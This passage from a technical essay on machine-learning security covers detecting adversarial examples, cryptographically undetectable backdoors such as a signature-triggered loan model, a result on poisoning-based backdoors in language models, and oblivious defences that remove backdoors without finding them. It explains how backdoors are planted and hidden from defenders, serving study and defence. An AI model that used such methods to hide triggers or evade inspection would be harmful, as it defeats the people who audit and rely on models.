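Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector and a classifier together accept and correctly classify ordinary pictures, and never accept a misclassified picture within a distance $\epsilon$ of an ordinary one. Tramèr showed how to turn this pair into a classifier that is correct for any alteration up to $\epsilon/2$.

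The new classifier receives a picture $x'$ that may be an altered version of $x$. It searches the pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts, and gives that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be correct.

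The search would take far too long to run, so the result doesn't provide a usable classifier. But it does mean that if a very reliable detector exists, then in principle so does a very robust classifier, which researchers have long tried and failed to build. Tramèr found that the results claimed for most of the published detectors he examined would imply such a breakthrough, and he concluded that readers should be suspicious of those claims.

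Robust classification still seemed far from solved in 2026. Even with ZePAD, the defence that combines three encoders, models misclassified almost half of the altered pictures on one task. The tests also didn't include an attacker who knows how the defence works, which Carlini and Wagner consider essential.

A simple check can still stop a particular attack. Rezaei and Liu's check for unusually large feature values worked even when the attacker knew about it. But it probably wouldn't detect a portrait whose features match those of the finance director's real photograph, because those values are ordinary for a face. The company could also count failed attempts at the door. That would reveal an attacker who tries one portrait for each likely public model, but not one who knows the right model and gets in on the first try.

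A defender can also look for backdoor triggers in incoming inputs. Zhang and colleagues left such methods out of their main comparison, partly because these methods can require up to 100 times as much computation per decision.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The detection methods above catch only some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that no practical method can detect certain backdoors, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The paper's two main results differ in the kind of access the defender has.

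One type of backdoor can be added to any classifier and is designed to escape a defender who can only query the model. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which a customer can place in details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount requested. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. As long as signatures can't be forged in practice, nobody without the secret key can find even one input on which the model differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't produce a new one. A defender who can read the model's weights, however, might notice the check.

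The other result does cover that defender, and it underlies the earlier example of a trainer who manipulates only the random numbers used in training. It applies to two simple kinds of network that begin with a layer of random features. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data, could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof for one kind of network relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the proof for the other relies on the difficulty of finding a group of points, all connected to one another, hidden in a random graph.

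These two kinds of network are much simpler than the models people download, but Khilar cites later work that extends undetectable backdoors to pre-trained image models and some deep networks. For transfer learning, it also matters whether the backdoor survives adaptation. The 2022 paper shows that the signature backdoor can persist through further training, but leaves open whether the backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights can too.

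The proofs also show a limit on what a defender can learn about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor through that method, the resulting classifier would look exactly like a robust one but have an adversarial example for every input. No efficient test could then certify that a downloaded model is robust.

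All these constructions require control over the weights or the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only influence the labels of training data can't achieve the same secrecy. Such an attacker supplies examples with and without the trigger, and the training procedure learns from them to tell the two apart. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn to recognise the trigger too. If the trigger is too complicated for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

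Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but neither did better than chance when the secret was hard to learn for cryptographic reasons.

The proof assumes that the defender has a representative set of correctly labelled inputs containing the trigger. A team that has just downloaded a suspicious model has no such set, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't provide one. The result shows that the trigger is no harder to learn than it was to plant, but it doesn't help anyone find the first examples. It also doesn't apply to attacks that optimise the poisoned images, such as feature collision, because in those attacks both the images and the labels carry information.

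### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from an older method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, which means it keeps only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. The user wants 37 + 45 but doesn't know whether the program gets that sum right. He picks a random number, say 68, and asks for three other results:

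$$37 + 68 = 5, \qquad 45 - 68 = 77, \qquad 5 + 77 = 82 \pmod{100}$$

The random number cancels out, so 82 is the answer to the original question. Each of the three steps has about a 15% chance of error, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers and takes the most common result, he is almost certain to get the right answer without having to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

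A backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker has chosen. Goldwasser and colleagues replace the suspicious input with random ones that look ordinary, query the model on those, and combine the answers. If the correct answers follow a linear rule, for example, the answer for $x$ is the sum of the answers for $r$ and $x - r$, for any $r$. The attacker can prepare a false answer for $x$ but can't predict which random inputs the defender will use.

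This works even against undetectable backdoors, and the defender only needs to query the model. But the correct answers must have a known mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as small decision trees. They also prove that no method can work for every task without some assumption of this kind.

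A defender can instead add random noise to the input several times and combine the model's answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* shows that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes. He can also make the model give the same wrong label to everything close to the chosen input, including the noisy copies. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues avoids this by querying the model far from the original input. However, their proofs don't cover face recognition, where nobody can write the correct answer for one portrait as a sum of the answers for two others.
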